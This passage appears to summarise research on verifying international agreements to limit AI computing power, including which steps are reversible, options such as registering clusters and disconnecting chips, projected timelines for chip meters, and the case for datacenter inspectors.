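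Barnett leaves open the possibility of restraint. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large datacenters, and chip production is even more concentrated. He classes a state's refusal to accept inspection as reversible, the spread of hardware as difficult to reverse, and progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse. Governments could limit the memory of unregistered clusters, require smaller clusters to register, or restrict research that makes training cheaper. Each step would make the agreement more intrusive, and limits on research would require monitoring scientists. As a last resort, states could disconnect their chips and let rivals confirm that the machines had no power. This would be simple to verify, but the states would lose the income from running existing models.

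Baker and colleagues agree that computing limits can't hold forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems long enough for governments to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

If work on the chip meters began in early 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. A 16-chip exemption would be too generous by early 2029 on the fast estimate of progress in algorithms, and by about 2035 on the slow one. An agreement that waited for the meters could therefore arrive too late to limit anything. This strengthens Scher and Thiergart's argument for starting with inspectors and cameras in existing large datacenters, while separate teams look for chips whose location is unknown.
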